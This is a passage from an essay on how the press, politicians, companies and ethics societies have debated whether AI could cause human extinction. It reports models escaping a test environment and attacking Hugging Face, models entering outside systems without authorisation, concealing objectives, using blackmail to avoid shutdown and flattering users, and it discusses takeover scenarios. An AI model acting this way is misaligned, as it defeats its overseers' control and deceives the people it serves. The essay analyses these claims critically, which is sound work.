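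An earlier survey partly supports him. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Many researchers were thus willing to report a risk of catastrophe in a survey before the statement appeared. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on a web forum, describes the organisers' aim as widening the "Overton window", the range of views people can express without seeming extreme. One commenter wrote under the post that ChatGPT had made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for existential risk. The commenter was a supporter, but the contrast with the laughter at the White House two months earlier makes this judgement plausible.

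More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day it was published. Hinton and Bengio were first on the list, followed by the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors from Beijing, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the pop singer Grimes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how rarely AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other, also signed. Neither LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, nor any of Meta's leaders signed.

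The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which does not have to mean that the risks are equal. A council can make burglary and murder both priorities without thinking them equally bad. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement, with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose described it as "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars".

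### Was it advertising?

The company heads' signatures made the statement newsworthy but also made people suspicious of it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. She wrote that AI, unlike a tsunami, has makers who could slow it down.

One proposed answer was that fear helped sell the product, because a machine that might end the world also sounds powerful enough to transform a business. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". The linguist Emily Bender thought the purpose was to distract people from what the companies were already doing, such as using other people's data.

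Another answer was that the companies wanted rules written to suit them. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated about a link with the companies' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then got a say in the laws politicians wrote. Altman's conduct gave this suspicion some support. Two weeks before the statement, he told the US Senate that governments should intervene, and he favoured licences for the makers of the largest models. A company that already has lawyers and safety staff can get a licence more easily than a new competitor can. When the European Union proposed rules that he thought went too far, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe, though he later backed down.

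Among the signatories, Hendrycks replied that many people in the field had privately held these fears for some time, and that governments should deal with AI's present harms as well as the risk of extinction. Altman told senators that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong" and that he wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Bengio gave reasons unrelated to business interests. As DW summarised them, a malicious person could instruct an AI system to do harm, or its makers could specify its goal badly. The system could also adopt harmful intermediate goals of its own, and in the longer run competition between AI systems could favour the selfish ones, as natural selection does among animals.

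The marketing explanation doesn't fit Hinton well, since he had just left his job at Google, or the many professors on the list. It also doesn't fit Altman's history very well, because he was warning about machines indifferent to people in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Nor does it explain why Meta, which also had AI to promote, didn't sign. The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because Altman could have sincerely feared extinction and still preferred remedies that suited his company. Neither motive affects whether the warning is true.

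At an event in Paris two weeks after the warning, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and a "projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He expected machines to outsmart people eventually, but he said they would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He compared asking in 2023 how to make them safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anybody had invented one. He also said that if people realised a design was unsafe, "you just don't build it".

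LeCun's turbojet comparison is a fair warning against designing safety measures for unknown machines. But engineers could learn from early jet crashes, while the people he was answering fear a first AI failure that leaves no one to learn from it. His last point assumes that the people who notice the danger are free to stop. In 2023 several companies were competing to build the same thing, so if one stopped, another might have carried on.

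### From Bletchley to the backlash

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech in October 2023, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The following week he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. Britain also announced a public institute to test new models.

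Governments had thus taken up the subject within six months, but in milder terms than "extinction". Their interest did not last in that form. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Donald Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. Also in February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

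Campaigners responded with stronger demands. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. They argue that engineers who train modern AI systems cannot choose exactly which goals the systems end up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made this way would pursue strange aims and kill everyone in the process, leaving no chance to try again. They want an international treaty to halt the work, with governments bombing illegal data centres if necessary to enforce it. The book's weak point is its certainty, because a reader can accept that nobody knows how to guarantee a safe superintelligence and still doubt that an unsafe one would kill everybody.

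In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but the heads of the leading labs did not sign.

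| Date | Organiser | What signatories asked for | Industry figures who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | Founders of DeepMind; heads of Tesla and Nvidia |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Elon Musk; few people from the leading labs |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treatment of extinction risk as a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
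| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; no heads of leading labs |

Apart from Musk, the heads of AI companies signed the statements that would have required nothing of them. In January 2026, Amodei still distanced himself from the campaigners, writing in an essay that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Later that year he was more worried, and wrote in another essay that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far off and that governments were at least a year behind the technology.

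### September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code and models. Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. That month more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

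On 7 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that such resignations had become fairly common. But this time, senior colleagues who were staying agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is one answer to Goudarzi's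 2023 question, but every company in the race can justify continuing by calling its competitors less responsible.

Hubinger was talking about literal extinction and about future systems. He said the risk from current models was low, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. He noted that people disagreed over whether the warnings were about the end of humanity or were "marketing hype" before the companies sold shares, and concluded that governments must step in "either way".

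Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) said that the fear "broke containment" by 10 September, and noted that the singer Sheryl Crow had joined the discussion. Two days later Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Musk supported him, and share prices fell the following Monday. The disaster Amodei described would have been survivable, but news reports that week moved easily from his essay to fears of an "AI-driven extinction event".

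### Trump's hoax and Trump's guardrails

President Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also dismissed the fear by comparing it with "the Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). The signatories of 2023 had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war to show that the risk was serious.

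Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that this matched what some of Trump's Silicon Valley allies were already saying. Trump's adviser David Sacks attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had signed the mildly worded 2015 letter, took a call from the president while on stage and agreed that there was too much alarm.

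Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics in 2023 had suspected instead that the companies would profit from the rules they requested. Which view is right depends on the rules. A licence that only rich companies can afford protects them from smaller competitors, whereas a slowdown that applied to everyone would be costly for companies that were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

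Trump's position moved back and forth that autumn. The day before the posts, he had rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). On 29 September he announced that he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In an interview, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats, provided that regulation did not put the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). Ten days after that report, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

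On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

### A warning to shareholders

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks. On 29 September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that American law requires for such a sale, included a warning of existential risk. The company published the text on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company shared this concern. The headline is slightly stronger than the sentence she quoted, because "existential" covers more than extinction.

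According to the rest of the warning, Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with bad goals could undermine that work. Some models had become better at concealing their objectives. After a large enough disaster, the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that four Anthropic models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. If that is right, these were failures of the kind Norbert Wiener described in 1960, in which a machine does what people asked in a way they did not want. The incidents support an early step in the argument for extinction but not the later ones.

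A prospectus is better evidence of a company's sincerity than an interview. The website The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a company can be liable for what it tells investors. But liability also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders sue over the warnings a company left out. Anthropic's filing makes it harder to believe that its warning about existential risk was only advertising, but it doesn't show how likely the company thought the outcome was.

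The warning did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This is only weak evidence that investors thought the warning was empty. They can profit by betting that a company will fail, but not by betting that everyone will die, so share prices are a poor measure of extinction risk.

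### What drove each surge?

New capabilities are the most obvious cause, but they seem to matter most when ordinary people can see them, as they could with ChatGPT just before the surge of 2023. In 2026, AI systems that could help build their successors alarmed both Amodei and Coxon. Yet the surge of 2014 came when AI systems were still fairly modest, and political interest faded in 2025 while the models kept improving.

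Organised campaigns seem to have influenced the wording of public claims more than their timing. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement put "extinction" into headlines, but journalists were already writing about AI every day. The 2025 campaign had a bestselling book and far more signatures than the 2015 letter. Three months later, Amodei still wrote as though alarm had peaked, although he had his own reasons to think so.

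Defectors got the most attention when someone else supported their claims. Hinton could rely on his own reputation, but Coxon was much less well known. His resignation might have gone largely unnoticed, like earlier ones, if Hubinger and Marks had not agreed with him and if the attack on Hugging Face had not happened two months before. In 2014 and 2023, people warning of extinction had no comparable event to cite. The planned share sales and the American elections in November gave business and political reporters more reasons to cover the story. Because these causes came so close together, it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much the attack contributed.

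## How have ethics societies and ethics charities discussed whether AI will kill us?

While company heads and politicians argued about extinction in the news, a few ethics societies and charities discussed AI with smaller audiences, in halls that usually host talks about how to live. Conway Hall in London held a lecture on the subject as early as 2013, and The Ethics Centre in Sydney has staged several events since 2017. Some had titles that suggest the end of humanity, such as "Will the Robots Win?" and "The Last Humans", but judging by their programmes, they were mostly about work, dignity and who is responsible for what machines do.

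### Conway Hall's programme

The Conway Hall Ethical Society, a membership organisation, owns and runs Conway Hall. The society began in 1787 as a congregation of dissenters who rejected the doctrine of eternal hell, according to Conway Hall's *Our Heritage*. Its members later rejected belief in the Trinity too, and by the end of the nineteenth century they were humanists, who base morality on reason and concern for others without appeal to a god. In 1888, under Stanton Coit, an American from the Ethical Culture movement, the society took the name South Place Ethical Society, which it kept until 2012. Conway Hall now describes itself as the only ethical society left in the United Kingdom.

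According to Open Charities' *Conway Hall Ethical Society*, the society registered as a charity in its present form in March 2014, to advance study, research and education in humanist ethical principles. Its speakers may call for a halt to AI, but the society's purpose is to teach and discuss, so a varied programme suits it better than a campaign. It began publishing a journal in 1895, at first largely to summarise the Sunday talks. According to Conway Hall's *Articles from the Ethical Society's publications*, the journal changed its name three times, ending as *Ethical Record*. It stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the society relaunched it in 2026 as the *Conway Hall Magazine*.

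Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, gave the September 2013 lecture. The Lecture List's *From artificial consciousness to human public goods* (2013) gives its subtitle as "A skeptical review of robot ethics". According to Conway Hall's announcement, *From Artificial Consciousness to Human Public Goods* (2013), Bryson disputed the common beliefs that nobody has achieved AI yet and that, if somebody did, people would owe the machine moral status, either as an agent responsible for its actions or as a "patient" that others can wrong. Bryson replied that AI was already everywhere, which gave people a good opportunity to re-examine such assumptions. The lecture was thus about what people owe to machines, and the announcement does not mention machines harming people.

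By the summer of 2015, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had put dangerous machines in the headlines, and Conway Hall held two events on AI within four weeks. Chris Bratcher, a former chair of the society, spoke at the June event. He thought people should "be very afraid for the basis of our society" because of unemployment. According to Conway Hall's *The Robots are Coming* (2015), he expected the effects of automation to make those of the Industrial Revolution look trivial. He thought the owners of machines would take the gains, permanent joblessness would follow, and the economy might collapse because people without wages cannot buy anything. He called this a "Marxist Armageddon", though the scenario involved widespread poverty and not human extinction.

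### "Waiting for GLaDOS"

The July event, held on the 16th (The Lecture List, 2015), was a panel named after GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the video game *Portal*. The geneticist and broadcaster Adam Rutherford chaired, and the speakers were the roboticist Alan Winfield, the philosopher Blay Whitby and Kathleen Richardson, who studied the ethics of robotics. In Conway Hall's *Waiting for GLaDOS*, the organisers asked whether people should worry more about "sentient machines, or the dumb algorithms" already in use. That choice leaves out the danger that Norbert Wiener and later writers had described, which comes from a capable machine with the wrong goal, whether or not it is sentient.

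Christie (2017) reported on the panel in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the online magazine Little Atoms. Winfield said that a G8 committee on existential threats had once asked him to brief it on the "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and that he had advised the committee that the singularity couldn't happen. Christie gives two versions of what he said next. In one, he told the committee to concentrate on more pressing issues such as climate change. In the other, he told it to treat the singularity only as a thought experiment. The versions are compatible, but only the first ranks one danger against another.

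Winfield thus answered no to the extinction question. Christie gives no argument for that answer, and "couldn't" now looks doubtful. By 2026, AI models were writing much of Anthropic's code. This falls well short of the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, but it makes it hard to maintain that machines could never help improve machines.

The panel was more persuasive about how easily machines can manipulate people. Whitby described an experiment at Tufts University in which students gave orders to a simple robot. When they told it to knock down a tower of blocks, it pleaded that the tower had taken an hour to build, and then struck a crying pose. By Whitby's account, 98% of the students stopped following their instructions and began to reason with the robot. Christie concluded that a machine doesn't need to be superintelligent to deceive people, and that much depends on who is using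 it to manipulate them. Christie meant this as a reason to worry less about superintelligence, but it also weakens the common reassurance that people could always switch a superintelligent machine off. If a simple robot can talk students out of knocking over blocks, a far more capable system might talk its operators out of switching it off.

The following year, the computer scientist Dirk Gorissen gave a Sunday talk on whether matters were as "apocalyptic" as the press made out. The apocalyptic outcomes in Conway Hall's *Will the Robots Win?* (2016) are mass unemployment and robots that decide when to shoot. Gorissen's main aim was to explain machine learning.

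The building did host an evening on extinction itself in October 2023, three weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Two outside groups organised it: the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, and Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment. A club called London Futurists supported them. The event was advertised on Meetup as a free discussion of the best and worst scenarios for humanity. The speakers included the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the Conservative MP Robert Buckland and Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. Both organisers already believed that the risk deserved urgent attention, and Conjecture also had a commercial interest in the solution.

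The society's own programme was still about work in June 2026, when Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* spoke there. Love Camden's *We Are Not Machines* (2026) summarises her argument that the real risk may be "robotizing ourselves", though people worry about "robotizing our work". O'Connor had met translators who spent their days correcting AI output and graduates who had been interviewed for jobs by software. They still had work, or hoped for it, but found it lonelier and less creative. She also met workers who had learned to control the new tools and liked their jobs better as a result.

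### "A.I., will it kill us?"

In *#ethicsfirst 06 • A.I., will it kill us?* (February 2024), Conway Hall's chief executive, Jim Walsh, starts from the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 short story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with that rule. It must also protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other duties.

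Walsh writes that these laws are finding new readers because AI has joined the things that "vie to be top of the heap" of public worries. He also lists climate change, war, pandemics, the cost of living and the honesty of politicians. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that governments can deal with all of them. Walsh describes the worries as competing with each other. That is probably closer to how most people experience the news, but it groups dangers that could kill everyone with lesser problems such as the cost of living.

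He then reasons that a machine might do harm because AI follows the programming people give it, and people are flawed. Someone might forget to install Asimov's laws or, as he personally fears, build in a "Whim Capacitor" that lets a machine act on its moods. Finally, he turns to the question in his title and suggests that an advanced thinking machine might decide that humans are "basic parasites" on the planet and that the logical course is to eradicate them. He allows that this is plausible but drops it in the next sentence, joking that he may have given a thousand film directors their next pitch.

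The parasite story is weaker than the usual argument for extinction risk. Humans damage the Earth, but that doesn't imply that anyone should eradicate them. A machine would reach that conclusion only if it cared much more about the planet than about the people on it, and Walsh doesn't explain where such values would come from. In the usual argument, the machine has no opinion of humanity and kills people because they interfere with its goals.

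Walsh finds it "of far more interest" to ask how a human being and an advanced AI would relate to each other. He draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who made ethics the starting point of philosophy. In Walsh's summary, Levinas thought that people in the Western tradition of reason try to understand everything they meet by fitting it into a system. This works well for objects. But when we look at another person this way, we treat them like a chair or a cup of coffee, because we aim to understand them rather than to respect them or leave them free. Levinas called this "totalising", and Walsh calls the totalising gaze "the cold hard stare of dehumanisation".

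Walsh asks whether AI will look at people like that. He doubts that any programming could fit machines perfectly to people, who are too varied and will not tolerate such treatment. He would like engineers to go beyond rules about harming, obeying and protecting, and asks whether they could hard-wire a "Levinasian Humanizer" that would make a machine respectful, kind and compassionate.

Walsh seems to have left extinction behind at this point, but he has come closer to the real argument for the risk, which concerns a machine that understands people completely and gives their lives no weight. Levinas's distinction between understanding someone and respecting them is similar to one Olle Häggström draws in reply to philosophers who expect a very clever machine to be good. Häggström's reply is that knowing all about morality is different from sharing it. Walsh treats the cold stare as an insult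 to human dignity and doesn't connect it to extinction, though it could also be the reason a machine lets everyone die.

### Could anyone hard-wire kindness?

The story that introduced Asimov's laws, *Runaround*, already gave reason to doubt them as a model. Two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. They give the order casually, and the robot's makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance, so it keeps circling the pool while the men wait for the selenium they need to survive. They could die even though the robot is following its rules correctly.

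Today's AI models are even further from Walsh's picture of machines that follow their programming. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, train it to predict text, then adjust it further according to the scores that people or other programs give its answers. They do not program its behaviour line by line or write code that instructs it to be kind, and nobody can reliably predict from the numbers how it will act in a new situation.

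Engineers can still use ordinary software to stop a model from sending a payment or opening a valve without a person's approval, however the model was trained. But this works only for actions that a programmer can specify in advance, and a programmer can't specify respect that way.

Developers can also train for kindness by writing down principles and rewarding answers that fit them. As with raising a child, they can reward only what they see, so a model may learn to produce whatever its graders find considerate instead of learning to be considerate. In an essay in the magazine *Humanist Perspectives*, the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo writes that ChatGPT learned to flatter its users rather than correct them. Graders might not notice when a model only seems considerate, since a few sad words and a crying pose were enough to win the sympathy of the students at Tufts.

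A follower of Levinas might object to the whole plan, because Levinas believed that responsibility begins when one person meets another and feels that person's claim on them, before any system of rules. A component that produces respect on command would be one more system. The objection is serious if the aim is a truly ethical machine, but it matters less for survival. A machine that reliably left people alive and in charge would remove the danger even if Levinas would not have called it good.

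If Walsh means "hard-wired" figuratively, he is asking for a solution to the alignment problem, and researchers do not have one.

### The Ethics Centre in Sydney

The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, raised AI as one of many troubles when it held a debate at Sydney Town Hall in October 2017 on whether the world was getting worse. The organisers' *Is the world getting worse?* (2017) lists problems ranging from terrorism and refugee crises to climate change and AI. They wrote that people "keep on designing technology that may ultimately replace us" and that "perhaps we're designing our own end". The same passage mentions the automation of jobs, so "replace" could refer to workers or to the human species. The speakers were the ethicist Clive Hamilton, the futurist Kristin Alford, the science journalist Signe Dean and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI. One AI specialist among four speakers was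 reasonable for such a broad debate, but it left little room to examine how technology might end humanity.

A 2025 event was devoted to AI, with the philosopher Tim Dean in conversation with Catriona Wallace, who works on AI ethics. The Ethics Centre later published a summary, *3 things we learnt from The Ethics of AI* (2025). The first lesson could easily have led to a discussion of extinction. Wallace called AI "a new species" because nobody really knows where it is going, and said it makes decisions its coders cannot always explain. Dean drew on Martin Heidegger's idea that even simple tools shape how people live, and said an AI system might go further because "the tool itself might have its own intentions, goals and interests".

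Much of the case for an AI takeover rests on the idea of a tool with its own goals that its makers don't understand. The next lesson in the summary, however, is about jobs. Wallace expected "mass unemployment" in entry-level positions and doubted that employers would retrain the people who lost them. If a basic income replaced wages, AI might also free people for art, philosophy and caring for each other. The last lesson is about companies. Wallace said that directors often leave ethical decisions to engineers, and that somebody must always answer for what an AI tool decides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the more alarming conclusion the same month, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

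The centre also runs the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, which held a one-hour session called *The Last Humans* on 22 August 2026. Toby Walsh returned, with the writer Cory Doctorow and Eleanor Gammell, who hosts discussions about being human in the age of AI. Despite the title, the organisers opened their description of the session with the question "What if the biggest threat isn't artificial intelligence, but belief in it?" They also asked whether AI was a bubble built on hype, and whether institutions were using it as an excuse to cut jobs and concentrate power. The session sold out. Tickets had gone on sale on 1 July, so the organisers had probably chosen their question before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that month.

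Belief in AI can do harm even if the AI is weak. A hospital that trusts a useless program will hurt patients, and investors who believe in a bubble will lose money when it bursts. But these harms are not evidence that AI is weak. If the technology is as capable as its makers say, belief in it makes the danger worse, because believers will fund its growth and let it make more decisions.

The festival quoted Doctorow as saying that nothing about AI "determines how it must be used", and that people can use it sometimes, always or never. This is a fair point against the billionaires he was attacking, who present their own plans as inevitable. It does not answer the fear of takeover, because it assumes that people will still be able to choose how AI is used. Dean had suggested on the centre's stage a year earlier that AI might not remain a tool.

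### Humanists: survival in the ninth principle

Humanist organisations outside Conway Hall have mostly approached AI in a similar way. Humanists International, the movement's global federation, has said it is interested in AI because the technology raises old philosophical questions about what it means to be human and has practical consequences for people's well-being and their ability to lead happy lives. In the United States, where the Ethical Culture movement began, the American Humanist Association held a panel on AI at its September 2024 conference, having promised a discussion of well-being, equity and human dignity.

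In July 2025 the federation's members met in Luxembourg and agreed on a declaration about AI. Humanists UK had drafted it with advice from AI experts, according to its article *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) has ten principles, most of them on matters such as democratic control, discrimination, jobs and artists' pay. The fifth includes a demand for long-term AI safety research. In the ninth, on future generations, the delegates ask governments and companies to prioritise reducing environmental harms and "long-term risks to human survival".

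So the humanists' declaration does mention extinction, but only in half a sentence that also covers the environment, which made it easy to lose. In June 2026 Lord Cashman, a patron of Humanists UK, recommended the declaration to the House of Lords and read out the themes of all ten principles. Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) quotes his list, in which the ninth theme is "the future generation". Neither the list nor the organisation's own comments on the debate, which are about dignity, freedom and flourishing, mentions human survival. The idea was lost when Cashman shortened a long document for a speech, without anyone needing to oppose it.

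DiCarlo's essay in Humanist Perspectives, *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, shows that humanists can discuss extinction at length. He acknowledges AI's benefits to medicine and science, and he covers unemployment and deepfakes. But he writes that people ought to lose sleep over a superintelligence that would be to humans as humans are to ants. It could avoid shutdown, copy itself across networks and pretend to share human goals. He points to tests in which existing systems used blackmail to avoid being shut down. He wants a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, and he warns that if humanity fails "there may simply be no one left to remember".

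His account moves too quickly from general AI to superintelligence. He suggests that superintelligence could follow within a year because growth would be exponential, and doesn't consider whether each improvement might be harder than the last. But he asks who gave a handful of company heads the right to take this decision for everybody, a moral question that is rare in the other humanist material. The question follows from humanist ideas about democracy and consent.

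DiCarlo warns in the essay that people think less critically when they leave the work to machines. He says in his last footnote that he ran a draft of the essay's second part through Anthropic's Claude and asked it to blend his own style with those of Carl Sagan and Christopher Hitchens.

### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV reached far more people than any ethical society when he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. The encyclical, a formal teaching letter, recalls *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 response to industrial capitalism. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Häggström finds much to admire in Leo XIV's letter and quotes his objection that aligning AI with human values isn't enough if a few people choose the values. Leo calls for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also describes the technology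 more accurately than Jim Walsh does, recognising that AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that even their designers don't fully understand them.

Häggström's main complaint is that Leo says nothing about the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes the same criticism and compares the encyclical's passages on biased algorithms and water use to an AI ethics paper from 2022. The Vatican could have gone further, because it had already discussed catastrophic risk in another document, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. A reader commenting on the article imagined the head of an AI company choosing between two encyclicals. In the first, which the reader said was the one Leo had delivered, the Pope lectures companies about data and water. In the second, he insists that nobody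 release an advanced model before independent testers have examined it.

Another reader commented that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that the pope might do harm by warning of risks that many people find exaggerated. This is a sensible reason to choose words carefully but a poor reason for silence, since Leo warns in the encyclical that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

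Häggström explains the silence by pointing to a paragraph in which Leo says that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and have no experiences, body or conscience. Häggström suggests that someone who believes this may find it natural to assume that AI could never challenge humanity's place in the world. Häggström may be right about Leo's reasoning, but the assumption doesn't follow. Chess programs beat people without having experiences. The lack of a conscience would make a powerful system more dangerous, so Leo's description of AI is compatible with the warning he left out.

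Häggström also thinks there is overwhelming evidence that an AI system, most likely Claude, wrote large parts of the encyclical. He uses such tools himself but is uncomfortable that an AI may have influenced a document about how humanity should deal with AI.

On 30 October 2026 Leo spoke to scientists at a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letters of 2015 and 2023. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes one participant, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, asked the Vatican for moral leadership.

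Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered them five considerations:

1. The future of AI is not fixed, so people are responsible for guiding it and sometimes for refusing it.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "an entity without a face".
3. Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective human control. He encouraged governments to take steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
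4. AI should serve the common good, above all the people most in need.
5. The world already knows many of the right principles and lacks institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice.

Extinction is not among the five, though Leo came close to it when discussing the first. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Russell had talked about everyone dying, but the Associated Press took its headline from Leo's remark that the lack of institutions is perhaps the most urgent challenge (*Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026).

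### From survival to dignity

These events and texts, fewer than twenty in all, are not a representative sample of ethics forums. Many of the sources are advertisements, which show what organisers planned, not what speakers said or audiences asked. Within this group, the question of extinction tends to become one about dignity, work or responsibility. Winfield openly rejected the question, while Jim Walsh and The Ethics Centre came close to it and moved on. Ethics forums may not be unusual in this, since *New York Times* articles about AI also rarely mentioned loss of control before 2016. Conway Hall's early programme may only have reflected what most people were discussing.

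The change of subject has advantages. Few people in a public audience can judge how likely a machine is to escape its makers, but most know something about work and about being treated with respect. Arguments from dignity can also lead to remedies that people who fear extinction want. Leo asked for shared standards and independent oversight of AI without quantifying the risk. In the Lords debate, Lord Clement-Jones observed that humanists, the Church of England and the Catholic Church were all pointing the same way. A dispute about the odds of extinction would probably have divided them.

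Talk about work can also be relevant to survival. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could gradually lose control of the future as the economy and culture come to need them less. O'Connor's translators, who correct a machine's sentences instead of writing their own, may be an early and very mild case of this.

But responsibility means something different when everyone might die. Wallace wanted somebody to answer for each decision an AI tool makes, and Leo wanted institutions that could provide remedies for the harm AI does. Both ideas work for a hospital program that ranks patients wrongly, because afterwards there is a victim to compensate and a company to pay. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to pay. To prevent extinction, somebody must have the power to stop a system before it hurts anyone.

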